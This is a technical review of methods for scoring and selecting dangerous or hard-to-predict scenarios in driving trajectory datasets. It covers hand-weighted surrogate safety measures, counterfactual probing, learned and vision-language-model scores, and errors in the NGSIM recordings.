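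Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein (2022), in *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets*, combine 14 indicators of interaction and unusual behavior. They set the score for a THW of one second to 1 and scale the other indicators relative to it. TTC contributes 2/TTC, and DRAC contributes a fifth of its value. They cap each of these contributions at 2 so that errors in the data cannot dominate. Their score for a whole track adds up only the increases over time, because they consider an unchanging situation not very interesting. Tailgating at a constant distance therefore adds nothing to the track's score.

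Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, took over these weights to find safety-relevant scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For every pair of road users $i$ and $j$, they compute several measures $u_k$, including inverse TTC, inverse THW, DRAC and recorded collisions. They take the maximum of each over time and add the results with weights $w_k$:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_k w_k\,\max_t u_k(i,j,t),\qquad S_i=I_i+\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}$$

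The individual score $I_i$ combines features of a road user's own motion, such as speed, acceleration, jerk and distance from common patterns of movement. The score for a scene is a weighted sum of the scores $S_i$, adjusted for the number of road users, with more weight on those close to a vehicle selected for prediction.

The maxima in this formula can come from different moments, so a driver who tailgates briefly, falls back and later closes in fast scores as high as one who tailgates and closes in fast at the same time. Because the formula sums over pairs, three mild interactions scoring 0.8 each also outrank a single serious one scoring 2.2. The adjustment for the number of road users applies only to the scene score, so ranking individual vehicles by $S_i$ still favors dense traffic.

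SafeShift's score also measures things other than danger. A fast car on an empty road can have a high individual score, and distance from common patterns measures rarity. Anyone who wants only dangerous samples would have to rank by the pair scores alone.

### The same three cars in opposite orders

The effect of weights and caps is easy to test on three of the cases above: the car closing in at 5 m/s, the tailgater, and the car approaching a slow queue. The table uses only TTC, THW and DRAC.

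| Scoring rule | Closing in | Tailgating | Approaching queue | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasmacher and colleagues' weights and caps | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | queue, closing, tailgating |
| The same weights without caps | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 | tailgating, queue, closing |
| Caps, with the weights and caps for TTC and DRAC doubled | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | queue, closing, tailgating |
| 1/THW + 4/TTC | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | tailgating, closing, queue |

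The last rule reverses the order of the first. The first rule's three scores are so close that a small change in any weight could reorder them. The cap alone moves the tailgater from first place to last, because it counts every headway under 0.5 s as 0.5 s.

These cases are invented, and a full recording would contain some that every rule ranks near the top. But close following is common on freeways, so how a rule treats tailgating could alone change a large part of a mined subset.

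The weights are empirical decisions, as are the thresholds that Stoler and colleagues say they avoid for that reason. Glasmacher and colleagues call their own scoring subjective, and they optimized it for city traffic. Expert judgment is also a rough guide. Glasmacher and colleagues asked 24 people with a background in automated driving or automotive engineering to rate the interaction in 20 traffic situations from 0 to 10, and the ratings for a single situation spanned 6.7 points on average. Their score matched the average rating better than it matched most individuals' ratings, which supports it as a summary of group opinion but doesn't show that the weights reflect crash risk.

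A developer can avoid weighting the measures by ranking samples on each measure separately and keeping the top of each list, much as one can rank errors along and across the road separately. The combined subset is larger, but the developer knows which measure each sample ranked high on.

### What if the driver had not reacted?

Measures computed from recorded motion give low danger scores to drivers who avoid trouble early. Suppose two cars travel at 25 m/s with a 30 m gap, and both brake at 3 m/s² at the same moment. The gap stays at 30 m, the TTC stays infinite and the DRAC stays at zero. The headway grows from 1.2 s to 3 s after five seconds. The situation looks harmless on TTC, DRAC and headway, but the follower would have hit the leader after 4.5 seconds if it had kept going at 25 m/s.

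Stoler and colleagues search for such cases by counterfactual probing. They replace one road user's future with motion at constant speed along its lane, as if the driver were distracted, while everyone else moves as recorded. Then they recompute the score and keep the higher of the original and new scores. In their tests, predictors' forecasts collided about twice as often in the top-scoring fifth of scenes as in the rest, with or without the probing.

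*ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan et al., 2026) turns this approach into a general toolkit. A user writes an adapter that converts a dataset into a common format, and the toolkit computes the features, scores and probes. Unlike SafeShift, it clips each feature at a threshold. Navarro and colleagues recalibrate the thresholds and weights from the data in each recording. Doing the same for NGSIM and highD could give two identical pairs of cars different scores in the two recordings.

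The toolkit's probe changes one road user at a time, testing the central vehicle against all others and each of the others against the central vehicle. It recomputes the interaction score after each change. It discards changes that raise the score by less than a set amount and keeps the one that raises it most.

This procedure combines hardness with danger. The substituted future is a constant-velocity forecast, so the score can rise only if the vehicle departed from that forecast and another road user was in the way. It does not rise for the lone braking car, which has no one in its way, or for the steady tailgater, whose actual motion already matches the forecast. SafeShift still gives the tailgater a high score because it keeps the higher of the two values, but a ranking by the *increase* in score would miss this driver.

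Navarro and colleagues ran the probe on 5,000 scenarios each from Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan, another urban driving dataset. Changing the central vehicle increased danger the most in 34.4%, 28.3% and 19.7% of scenarios, respectively, and changing another road user did so in a further 36% to 40%. The probe found some hidden danger in more than half of the scenarios in every dataset. That is far too many for a mined subset, so scenarios have to be selected by the size of the increase. Navarro and colleagues suggest that traffic density explains the differences between datasets. The clips also range from 6 to 11 seconds, and longer clips give an unresponsive driver more time to reach another road user.

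They have not reported results for highD or exiD. A drone recording has no central vehicle, so the user would have to treat each vehicle as the central one in turn. On exiD's ramps, the toolkit's probe could also create false collisions, because it continues at constant velocity instead of following the lane. On a curve with a radius of 300 m, a car that continues straight at 20 m/s is a full lane width off course after about 2.3 seconds. SafeShift's version avoids this by following the lane.

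### Rating the situation instead of the driver

*Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues, 2020) objects to choosing test cases by danger measures at all. A low TTC in a recording partly reflects how well a human drove. An automated vehicle in the same situation might brake earlier and avoid the danger, or get into danger where the human did not. The paper therefore uses "critical" only for the outcome of a drive and rates the difficulty of the situation separately, as "complexity".

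The study treated each vehicle in highD in turn as the one to be replaced. Of 110,507 vehicles, 67,455 had a "challenger", meaning another vehicle that would force the replacement to react. For each of these, the study computed 13 attributes at every moment, each scaled from 0 to 1. The attributes include the number and speeds of surrounding vehicles, how predictable their motion is if constant acceleration is assumed, the time gaps, the blocked escape routes and the area hidden from view. A scenario's complexity is the highest weighted sum of these attributes at any moment.

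The weights are a compromise between two surveys. In one, 25 experts rated the importance of the attributes, and in the other, 20 of them rated videos of 20 scenarios. Eleven of the 13 weights are between 0.077 and 0.1. The other two, for the number of surrounding vehicles (0.01) and the time left to brake (0.02), are much lower. The score is therefore close to a plain average of eleven attributes, and the choice of attributes matters more than the small differences between their weights. An average of so many attributes is rarely extreme, and only eight scenarios reached the top band when Ponn and colleagues divided the scale into three equal bands.

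Ponn and colleagues illustrate their argument with vehicle 1034 in highD's recording 25. An earlier study had used the vehicle as an example of a critical situation, but its complexity is 0.37, just under the average of 0.38, because it was moving at about 20 km/h and had room to swerve. They conclude that the human simply drove badly, and that the case would add nothing to a catalog of tests for automated vehicles.

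That conclusion does not follow for testing a trajectory predictor. The predictor has to forecast what other drivers do, including bad ones, and no automated vehicle takes over the recorded driver's role. Vehicle 1034 may therefore be a good test of a car's predictor even if it is a poor test of its planning software.

To check the score, Ponn and colleagues let a simple automated driver take over in 650 scenarios each of the lowest, average and highest complexity. After they removed accidents that were not its fault, it crashed in 2 of 645, 13 of 595 and 22 of 416 scenarios. This rise in the crash rate from 0.3% to 5.3% is good evidence that the score tracks difficulty for this driver. However, the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion and could not react to the automated driver, which is one reason the researchers had to drop more than a third of the most complex scenarios. A better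 driver might also fail in different scenarios.

*Determining the Tactical Challenge of Scenarios to Efficiently Test Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that a single number does not show why a scenario is difficult. It proposes instead describing highway scenarios by the lane changes they require and how difficult those changes are.

### Searching highD with a sentence

*Chat2Scenario* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a web application for developers who know what kind of event they want and need only its dangerous examples. The user describes a scenario in ordinary language, for example a car that accelerates and cuts in from the left, and chooses a danger measure and a threshold. GPT-4 translates the description into labels for each vehicle's speed changes, lane changes and position. The program then uses fixed rules to search the highD tracks for matches. It computes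 the chosen measure only for the part of the scenario that fits the description, and discards matches that do not meet the threshold. It does not rank the remaining matches, although a user could sort them by the same measure.

Zhao and colleagues compared the search with hand-made labels for one 27-minute recording.

| Scenario | Share of labeled cases found | Share of results that were correct |
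|---|---|---|
| Following | 75% | 99% |
| Cut-in | 86% | 92% |
| Cut-out | 89% | 95% |

Many of the missed following cases were shorter than the program's minimum duration. The test covers the search but not the danger filter. The hand-made labels leave out acceleration and braking, which were too hard to judge by eye. The search also cannot find anything the labels do not describe, such as a cancelled lane change in which the car never enters the next lane.

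### Where to put the threshold

The user of such a filter still has to make the hardest choice, which is where to set the TTC threshold. Ponn and colleagues count a TTC below 1.5 s as critical. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenarios, uses 1.0 s for a near miss and 0.5 s for an unsafe event. Kruber and colleagues cite US requirements that automatic braking systems warn the driver at 2.0 to 2.4 s at the latest, depending on the situation. They also describe a test-track study in which only 25% of 64 distracted drivers avoided a collision after a warning at 2.1 s. A TTC of 1.2 s is therefore safe by *AgentDrive*'s thresholds but critical by Ponn and colleagues', and it would leave many distracted drivers too little time to respond.

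DRAC has a similar problem at the other end of its scale, because it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Navarro and colleagues clip it at 20 m/s², while *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at intersections with traffic lights, excludes all values above 10 m/s². A pair of cars with a DRAC of 15 m/s² would rank near the top under the first rule but be excluded under the second.

Keeping a fixed share of samples requires no cutoff and suits these measures better. *Simulating the Unseen* describes them as reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for absolute risk. Using cutoffs on several measures also means deciding whether a sample must meet all of them or just one. If the cutoffs are 3 s for TTC and 1 s for THW, requiring both excludes the closing car, the tailgater and the car approaching the queue, while requiring either one keeps all three.

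## Criticality scores learned from data

Danger measures leave someone to choose weights and thresholds by hand. Several groups have instead trained a model to produce the score. For each training example, the model needs an input $x_i$, such as the motion of the vehicles in a scene, and a label $\ell_i$, the value it should return. Training adjusts the model's parameters $w$ to bring its outputs $g_w(x_i)$ as close as possible to the labels:

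$$\min_w \sum_i L\big(g_w(x_i),\,\ell_i\big)$$

where $L$ measures the size of a mismatch.

Any recording supplies inputs for training, but labels are hard to get because crashes, the natural label for danger, are far too rare in ordinary traffic. Researchers instead label the data using a risk formula, crashes in a simulator, the predicted reactions of other vehicles, or the judgment of a general vision-language model. A model can at best reproduce its labels, so this choice largely determines what the score measures. Other methods need no labels and learn from the distances that drivers normally keep.

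### A network that imitates a risk formula

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, trained a network on labels from a formula with two factors. One factor is a "driver risk field", which represents where a driver would expect a possible collision. It fades with distance ahead of the car, reaches further at higher speeds and widens in turns. The other factor is a cost for each neighbor. For a vehicle $i$ and a neighbor $j$ with velocities $v_i$ and $v_j$, it is

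$$C_{ij}=w_b C_{\text{base}}+w_a\ln\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}M\lVert v_j\rVert^2\right)+w_r\ln\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}M\lVert v_j-v_i\rVert^2\right)$$

where $M$ is a vehicle's mass and the $w$'s are weights. The vehicle's total risk is the sum over its neighbors.

This formula gives a steady tailgater a positive risk because the first two terms do not require a difference in speed. But the logarithms compress large differences. In the two earlier cases, one car closes in at 5 m/s and the other approaches a slow queue at a relative speed of 20 m/s. With a mass of 1,500 kg, the last logarithm is 9.1 for the first car and 11.9 for the second, or 30% higher, while the deceleration needed to avoid a crash differs by a factor of more than six. A network that learned the formula perfectly would also learn this compression.

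The network receives the past motion of all road users and a map. It predicts their future positions and a sequence of risk values, which a further step combines into one score per scene. The risk labels come from applying the formula to the recorded future. Xiong and colleagues trained the network on INTERACTION, a collection of traffic recordings from merges, intersections and roundabouts. They also tested it on FLUID, which has recordings of busy city intersections and its own risk labels.

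| Score | AUROC | Average precision | Correct in top 100 | Correct in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | 0.501 | 0.601 | 67% | 58.4% |
| Time headway | 0.676 | 0.777 | 98% | 73.2% |
| PODAR, an earlier risk model | 0.726 | 0.785 | 89% | 76.8% |
| Trained network | 0.792 | 0.825 | 95% | 79.9% |

Testing against the FLUID labels is a real check because they do not come from the training formula. The network gave the best ranking overall, but plain time headway did slightly better for a very short list.

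The precision figures also look better than they are. Post-encroachment time ranked the samples no better than chance, and a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of positive samples, so about 60% of the test samples were probably labeled as risky. The 80% precision in the top 1,000 is about a third higher than a random ranking would achieve. Precision could be much lower on a freeway, where far fewer samples are dangerous.

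The comparison leaves out the formula itself. This matters because someone mining a recording can already see what happened next and could apply the formula directly. Xiong and colleagues argue that this takes too much computation, but they report a time only for the network, 38 ms per frame, and none for the formula.

Predicting risk from the past also loses information. Suppose 100 drivers close in on a slower car, and their histories look alike. Ninety-five brake in good time, which the formula scores as 1, and five brake late, which it scores as 9. A network trained on squared errors would give all of them about 1.4. (Xiong and colleagues' training gives large errors less weight, which would pull the value closer to 1.) Applying the formula to the recorded futures would rank the five late brakers highest. The network's score can account for several possible futures, but not for which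 one happened, so it suits a warning in a moving car better than a search for the samples that went wrong.

### When the test uses the same rule as the training

The FLUID test is valuable because some learned scores have been tested only against the labels they were trained to reproduce. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, labeled 5.5 million objects in simulated accident scenes as critical or not. They describe two labeling rules. The first counts an object as critical if three existing danger measures all flag it, and the second does so if the area the object could reach overlaps the automated car's path.

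Gamerdinger and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 80% of the data. On the remaining 20%, it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of critical objects found) of 0.94. The best existing measure, a safe-distance rule, reached 0.35. The researchers conclude that learned models generalize much better than hand-made measures.

A high score shows only that the forest has learned the labeling rule, because both rules work from positions, sizes and speeds, which the forest also receives. The existing measures score badly largely because they differ from the rules that produced the labels. The first rule labels an object critical when all three measures flag it, so each measure finds every object labeled this way. Time to collision, one of the three, found only 8% of the critical objects, so the labels in this test must depend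 mainly on the reachable areas.

Gamerdinger and colleagues also chose the forest's decision threshold on the test data, which makes its results look slightly better. Since vehicles in these simulated scenes do collide, a better check would have been to report how early the forest flagged the vehicle that was about to hit the car.

### Crashes from a simulator

A simulator can generate enough crashes to train a network to recognize dangerous scenes without a formula that defines danger. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele et al., 2025) uses a simulator to train ScenarioNN, a network that estimates the probability that a scene is critical. The paper's method for evaluating predictors uses this probability to give more weight to varied forecasts in critical scenes and to accurate forecasts in simple ones.

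ScenarioNN receives data on seven road users over 15 time steps, with 14 numbers per road user at each step covering position, velocity, acceleration and motion relative to the neighbors. The network treats the scene as a graph and links two road users if they are within 5 m of each other at the first step. It passes information along the links, averages over the road users at each step and feeds the 15 averages to a recurrent network, which returns the probability. The training scenes come from the MetaDrive simulator, where a collision check provides the labels.

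Of the held-out simulated scenarios that ScenarioNN labeled critical, 89% were critical. This precision depends heavily on how common critical scenarios are, and Da and colleagues do not report what share of them the network found. If half of the held-out scenarios were critical and the network found 80% of those, it raised false alarms on about 10% of the harmless ones. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be only about 8% on a freeway recording in which 1% of scenes are critical.

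The 5 m limit on links is a more specific obstacle on freeways. If positions refer to vehicle centers, two cars 4.5 m long, one behind the other, are linked only when the gap is under half a meter. Even a car tailgating at 10 m has no link to its leader, so the network would have to detect the danger from the relative-motion numbers alone. The method also sets links only once, at the first step, so a vehicle that comes close later gets no link. The paper uses highway driving as its example of a simple scene.

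Simulated crashes also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. If they react more slowly than people do, the labels will mark situations as critical that real drivers resolve easily. Da and colleagues applied ScenarioNN to 9,059 real scenarios from nuScenes, but only as part of their evaluation method, where it helped the scores track driving performance. Nobody checked whether the real scenes it rated highly were dangerous.

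*PRISMA* (2023) describes a way to make simulated crashes more realistic. The method takes the variation in drivers' behavior from local recordings, simulates many random continuations of a situation, and estimates the probability of a crash from the outcomes. A developer can replace the simulated human driver with a model of an automated system to estimate that system's risk in the same situation.

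### How strongly would others react?

Another source of labels is a trajectory predictor that already knows something about how drivers respond to one another. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, score a scene by how much its forecasts change when one vehicle behaves differently:

$$S(\xi)=\mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{F}(\xi),\,\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{G}(\xi))\big)$$

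Here $\xi$ is the scene, $\mathcal{G}$ edits the motion of one vehicle, $\mathcal{F}$ forecasts the motion of the others, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two forecasts. The predictor learns from recorded trajectories, so nobody has to label a scene for risk.

Ding and colleagues compared several versions. The best one replaced the vehicle's past with short pieces of motion from elsewhere in the dataset, such as a lane change, excluding any that would cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road. It used the Wasserstein distance for $\mathcal{D}$, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one forecast into the other.

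Steady tailgating shows what this adds. If the leader's new past has it braking at 3 m/s², a close follower has to brake about as hard. Over the study's four-second forecast, that moves the follower's expected position back by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\cdot 4^2=24\ \text{m}$$

while a car far away barely changes its forecast. The scene should score high even though time to collision and prediction error both miss it. This works only if the predictor has learned how followers respond to braking, and did not just learn to extend each track.

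Ding and colleagues used human judgments as an independent check on their scores. Five annotators each looked at 1,000 pairs of nuScenes scenes and chose the more interactive scene in each pair. The researchers then trained a model on these choices and used it to rank all the validation scenes. The best versions of their scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.83 with this ranking, while rule-based scores stayed below 0.3.

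That is strong agreement, but with a model of the annotators' preferences rather than with the annotators directly. The preference model was built on a motion-prediction network, so the two rankings may share some biases. The annotators also judged interaction, which differs from danger and from prediction difficulty. Two cars that smoothly take turns at a merge, for example, interact a lot but may be safe and easy to predict.

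A second test measured danger more directly. Ding and colleagues divided the validation scenes into five equal groups by score and ran two planners in them, one that kept its lane and speed and one that was a trained network. For both planners, the average time to collision fell as the score rose. An average over a fifth of the data can show this trend even if the score ranks individual scenes poorly, so the result supports using the score for broad selection more than for finding the worst 1%.

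Most of the false positives came from forecasts that changed a lot after a small change in the input. This instability is a concern for noisy recordings. Ding and colleagues tested only city driving. On highD, a user would have to edit each vehicle in turn, as with counterfactual probing.

### Asking GPT-4V how difficult a scene is

A general vision-language model can return a score without training for the task. In *Hard Cases Detection in Motion Prediction by Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to judge scenes from nuScenes. The model received three consecutive frames from six cameras, an overhead view with a map and numbered road users, and two worked examples. It had to rank the road users from hardest to easiest to predict, rate the whole scene from 1 to 10, and explain both.

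Yang and colleagues first compared GPT-4V's ranking of road users with the errors of UniAD, a network that predicts motion directly from camera images. The best of the seven input combinations they tried had a Kendall's τ of 0.14, so GPT-4V put 57% of the pairs in the same order as UniAD's errors. Chance would give 50%, and the other six combinations ranged from 51% to 54%. The agreement is very weak, although Yang and colleagues take it as confirmation that GPT-4V can detect hard cases.

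The reference may be part of the problem, because a second prediction network, ViP3D, showed no correlation with UniAD on three of the four measures of agreement, although both were trained on the same data. If the road users that are hardest to predict differ between two networks, a general model is unlikely to match either. GPT-4V is also several generations old, and a current model might do better.

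The second experiment tested whether the scene ratings help in choosing training data. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V rate 451 randomly chosen scenes. It declined to rate five of them and rated over half of the rest 6 or higher. They then trained UniAD's prediction stage on 100 or 200 scenes rated 7 to 9 and, for comparison, on the same number of scenes drawn at random from the 451. The table gives the minADE on the test data.

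| Training scenes | Vehicles, random | Vehicles, GPT-4V | Pedestrians, random | Pedestrians, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.08 m | 0.97 m | 1.13 m | 1.07 m |
| 200 | 0.97 m | 0.93 m | 1.03 m | 1.03 m |
| All 28,130 | 0.71 m | | 0.82 m | |

With 100 scenes, GPT-4V's choice lowered the vehicle error by 10%. With 200 scenes, the gain shrank to 4% for vehicles and disappeared for pedestrians. These differences are small given that each setting seems to have had only one training run.

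The gain may also have come from something other than difficulty. Yang and colleagues instructed GPT-4V to give high scores to dense traffic, so the selected scenes probably contained more road users than random ones, and so more trajectories to learn from. Selecting the scenes with the most vehicles, which doesn't require a vision-language model, would have tested this. They also did not compare the 1-to-10 ratings with UniAD's errors on the same scenes, so the direct evidence concerns only the ranking of individual road users.

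The method would be at a disadvantage on freeway recordings. The instructions suggest a low score for a straight road with few vehicles, which describes much of highD. HighD was also filmed from above, so it has no images from a driver's viewpoint. GPT-4V agreed with UniAD on 52% of pairs when given only the overhead view.

### Learning from the distances that drivers keep

Xiong, Gamerdinger, Da, Ding, Yang and their colleagues did not test their scores on highD, exiD or NGSIM. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) used highD and took a different approach in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*. They trained a model on ordinary driving, without crash or risk labels, to estimate how far apart two vehicles normally are, given both vehicles' speeds and lengths, their relative speed, the direction from one to the other, and the acceleration of the vehicle that changes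 lanes. The distance itself is the training target, so every recorded moment is a labeled example.

The model returns a whole distribution of distances. From this one can read $F(s)$, the share of comparable interactions in which the vehicles are closer than the observed distance $s$. Jiao and colleagues convert it into an intensity:

$$\hat{n}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\big(1-F(s)\big)}$$

The intensity of an interaction is the number of comparable interactions for which there is an even chance that none came closer than it did. If 4% of comparable interactions are closer, the intensity is 17. In one lane change in highD it reached 494, so only about 0.14% of comparable interactions would have been closer.

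They trained the model on highD trajectories that involve lane changes, then tested it on 66 near-crashes from an American study of instrumented cars in the early 2000s. This is a demanding test of transfer because the roads, drivers and sensors differ from those in highD. To succeed on an event, the model had to give a warning in the three seconds before the vehicles were closest, and none in the event's first three seconds.

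| Measure | Threshold | Near-crashes with a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intensity | 17 | 63 of 66 | 3 |
| Time to collision | 4.2 s | 62 of 66 | 0 |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash | 0.45 m/s² | 61 of 66 | 5 |

The learned score did about as well as time to collision, which needs no training. Jiao and colleagues chose all three thresholds on these same events, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new events. Nearly all the near-crashes involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind, the case that time to collision was designed for.

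The learned score should be more useful for lane changes. Among 13,364 lane changes in highD, the learned score alone flagged 665 conflicts, a two-dimensional time to collision alone flagged 18, and both flagged another 67. But highD has no labels to show how many of the 665 were dangerous. Also, if the model fits the traffic well, about 4% of all the moments it learned from will have an intensity above 17, the threshold for a conflict, however safe that traffic was.

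The score therefore measures unusual closeness, which reflects both rarity and danger without fully measuring either. If most drivers in fast, dense traffic follow half a second behind the car ahead, the model learns that this is normal. The model can also miss a danger that a driver has begun to resolve. In one of the near-crashes, a driver had to brake to avoid a vehicle that merged in front. The model treated the braking as part of the situation, and the estimated probability of a conflict stayed below 50%.

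*Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a later version in a much larger test, on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9, and the warnings came a median of 2.6 seconds ahead. This score has the best evidence in the group of a link to real danger, but that evidence is about warning of an imminent collision. A score that does this well may not put the right samples in the top 1% of a freeway recording.

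Extreme value theory offers another way to estimate crash risk from near misses without crash labels. Analysts fit a curve to the most extreme values of a danger measure and extend it to the point of collision. Salah and colleagues describe studies that did this with drone and roadside recordings, and one that used sensor data from automated vehicles in three American cities. The resulting estimate is more informative about a road or a period than a count of near misses. The method does not by itself rank the samples better, because extending the curve of a single measure leaves their order by that measure unchanged.

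A score can also be learned from crash records without a numerical risk label for every moment. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) trains a score on pairs of situations, labeled only by which one is riskier. The comparisons draw on crash and near-crash records, conflict-free driving, and physically altered versions of recorded situations. The same method can adjust existing danger measures and merge them into one score. Comparison labels suit mining well because choosing the top 5% of a recording requires only the right order.

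## Recording errors and unpredictable futures among the top-ranked samples

Every score described so far depends on the recorded positions being right. If a car's track jumps 4 m sideways, the sample gets a large prediction error, a low density and perhaps a near-collision with the car alongside, even though the driver did nothing unusual. Mining selects samples with extreme scores, so it concentrates such faults. Suppose 40 of 2,000 samples contain a serious fault, and half of those score in the top 5%. Then 20 of the 100 mined samples are faulty, a rate of 20% compared with 2% in the full set.

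Even in good recordings, some of the most extreme cases are recording faults. Kruber and colleagues found such faults in highD, and Sonntag and colleagues found them in exiD. NGSIM, the recording used by Ding and Zhao and by Lyu and colleagues, is much noisier.

### What is wrong with the NGSIM tracks

Speeds and accelerations in NGSIM come from differences between successive positions, and taking differences magnifies small errors. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and frames are $\Delta t$ apart, the errors in speed and acceleration have standard deviations

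$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{2}\,\Delta t},\qquad \sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_x}{\Delta t^2}$$

as Thiemann and colleagues show. At ten frames per second, a position error of 10 cm becomes an acceleration error of 24 m/s², more than twice the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage.

The published accelerations are less extreme than that, but about 10% of those for I-80 and US-101 are beyond ±3 m/s². *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) reports over 11% in its sample, which includes a car that switches between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. The speeds also cluster at values about 0.7 m/s apart. Thiemann and colleagues suspect that a processing step caused the clustering.

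*Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists larger faults: negative speeds, negative gaps between vehicles, and sudden jumps forward, backward or to the side. Krajewski and colleagues mention collisions that never happened. But some apparent collisions are real cases of cars driving side by side in one lane. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, report that cars sometimes did this where an on-ramp joins I-80 and the outer lane is over 18 feet (5.5 m) wide. A program that looks only at lane numbers and distances along the road would count such a pair as a crash.

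Comparing the tracks with the video reveals errors that the tracks alone do not. In *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*, Coifman and Li (2022) took the line of pixels along the middle of a lane from every frame and placed these lines side by side, so that each vehicle appeared as a stripe. To check a vehicle's track, they shifted each line back by the distance the vehicle had traveled according to that track. If the track is accurate, the stripe becomes a flat band, and any wobble is a position error. For one truck on I-80, the error went from 1.2 m in one direction to 7.3 m in the other within 80 m of road.

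They also found that neighboring cameras overlapped, by 2.1 m in one case, although the NGSIM team had assumed a perfect join. The tracks include the overlapping road twice, so vehicles seem to double their speed for a moment and then brake. I-80 has six of these joins in 500 m. In an eight-second sample, a car at 10 m/s covers 80 m, so most of its samples probably include a join.

Zhang and Jin (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Res-UNet+*, plotted the I-80 tracks over similar pictures and found problems in almost every stop-and-go wave. Recorded positions drifted away from the vehicles most often where vehicles joined or left a congested platoon. The software also misplaced trucks and buses because it treated features high on the vehicle as points on the road surface. In one case, after vehicle 2144 moved from lane 5 to lane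 4, the software labeled its positions as those of vehicle 2143.

### How a fault turns into a maneuver

Suppose two cars drive side by side, 3.5 m apart, and the software swaps their labels. Each track moves one lane sideways in a tenth of a second, an impossible 35 m/s. Smoothing makes this fault harder to recognize. The half-second smoothing width that Thiemann and colleagues chose for positions spreads most of the sideways movement over about 1.5 seconds and lowers the peak speed to 3.7 m/s. The result looks like a violent swerve, the kind of event that a search for abrupt lane changes is meant to find. If the software corrects the swap two seconds later, each track resembles a cancelled lane change.

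Drift in a vehicle's recorded position can look like braking. If the truck's recorded position went from 7.3 m too far ahead to 1.2 m too far back during one five-second forecast, the track would be 8.5 m shorter than the distance the truck drove. A perfect forecast of the truck's motion would then have a final error of 8.5 m, the same as if the truck had braked at 0.68 m/s² without warning. For comparison, RA-GAT's RMSE on Ding and Zhao's hardest 5% was 9.36 m.

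### Which mined cases are in doubt

Ding and Zhao do not mention cleaning the tracks. Their feature segments average out some random errors, but not a swapped label, which can leave a track in the wrong lane for several seconds. The cancelled lane change and unusual sideways movement they report could therefore be real or recording errors. The three cars accelerating out of dense traffic are also doubtful, because Zhang and Jin found drift most often in congestion. The car that braked behind another is more credible, because the leader's track independently shows a reason to brake.

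A faulty track would cause large errors in any predictor, so the large errors of all three predictors on the mined samples don't show whether the tracks are accurate. A few faulty samples could also account for much of the reported increase in RMSE. If ten of the 100 mined samples were faulty, with errors of 20 m each, removing them would reduce the increase for RA-GAT from 108% to about 70%, assuming RMSE is pooled over samples.

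Lyu and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to recording errors, because one bad frame can determine a scene's score. Their limit on jumps, 10 m per frame or 100 m/s, allows a sideways jump of a whole lane. In their example of unstable car following, acceleration oscillates rapidly. They attribute this to constant use of the accelerator and brake, but *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* treats the same pattern as a processing error. Drift and swapped labels could also produce the sudden braking and abrupt lane changes in Lyu and colleagues' other clusters.

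Most of the video evidence concerns I-80, but Lyu and colleagues used only US-101. The step-like speeds occur at both sites, but swapped labels may not be equally common at both.

Watching the video would settle most of these cases. The footage from both freeways is public, according to the official dataset page, *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*. A reviewer could check the mined tracks and an equal number of random tracks against the footage, without knowing which were which. Ding and Zhao's top 5% is only 100 samples, and both baselines missed 388 scenes in Lyu and colleagues' study, so the review would take days rather than months. Neither study reports such a check. If the mined tracks had clearly more faults than the random ones, the researchers would have to recompute their error figures without the faulty samples.

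### Filters and smoothing

A stricter filter would be an easy improvement, but it needs a separate limit on sideways movement. If no car exceeded 40 m/s, none moved more than 4 m between frames. A 4 m limit would still miss a one-lane label swap, which moves the track by only about 3.6 m, including a meter of forward travel. The sideways limit could be perhaps 0.5 m per frame, which would still allow a sideways speed of 5 m/s.

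Limits on acceleration are harder to set. A tenth of all acceleration values in NGSIM fall beyond ±3 m/s², and each sample has 80 frames, so discarding every sample that contains one such value could remove most of the dataset. It would also remove real emergency braking, which can reach 8 m/s² or more. Computing acceleration over half-second steps instead of single frames greatly reduces the error, because the same 10 cm position error then changes the acceleration by only about 1 m/s².

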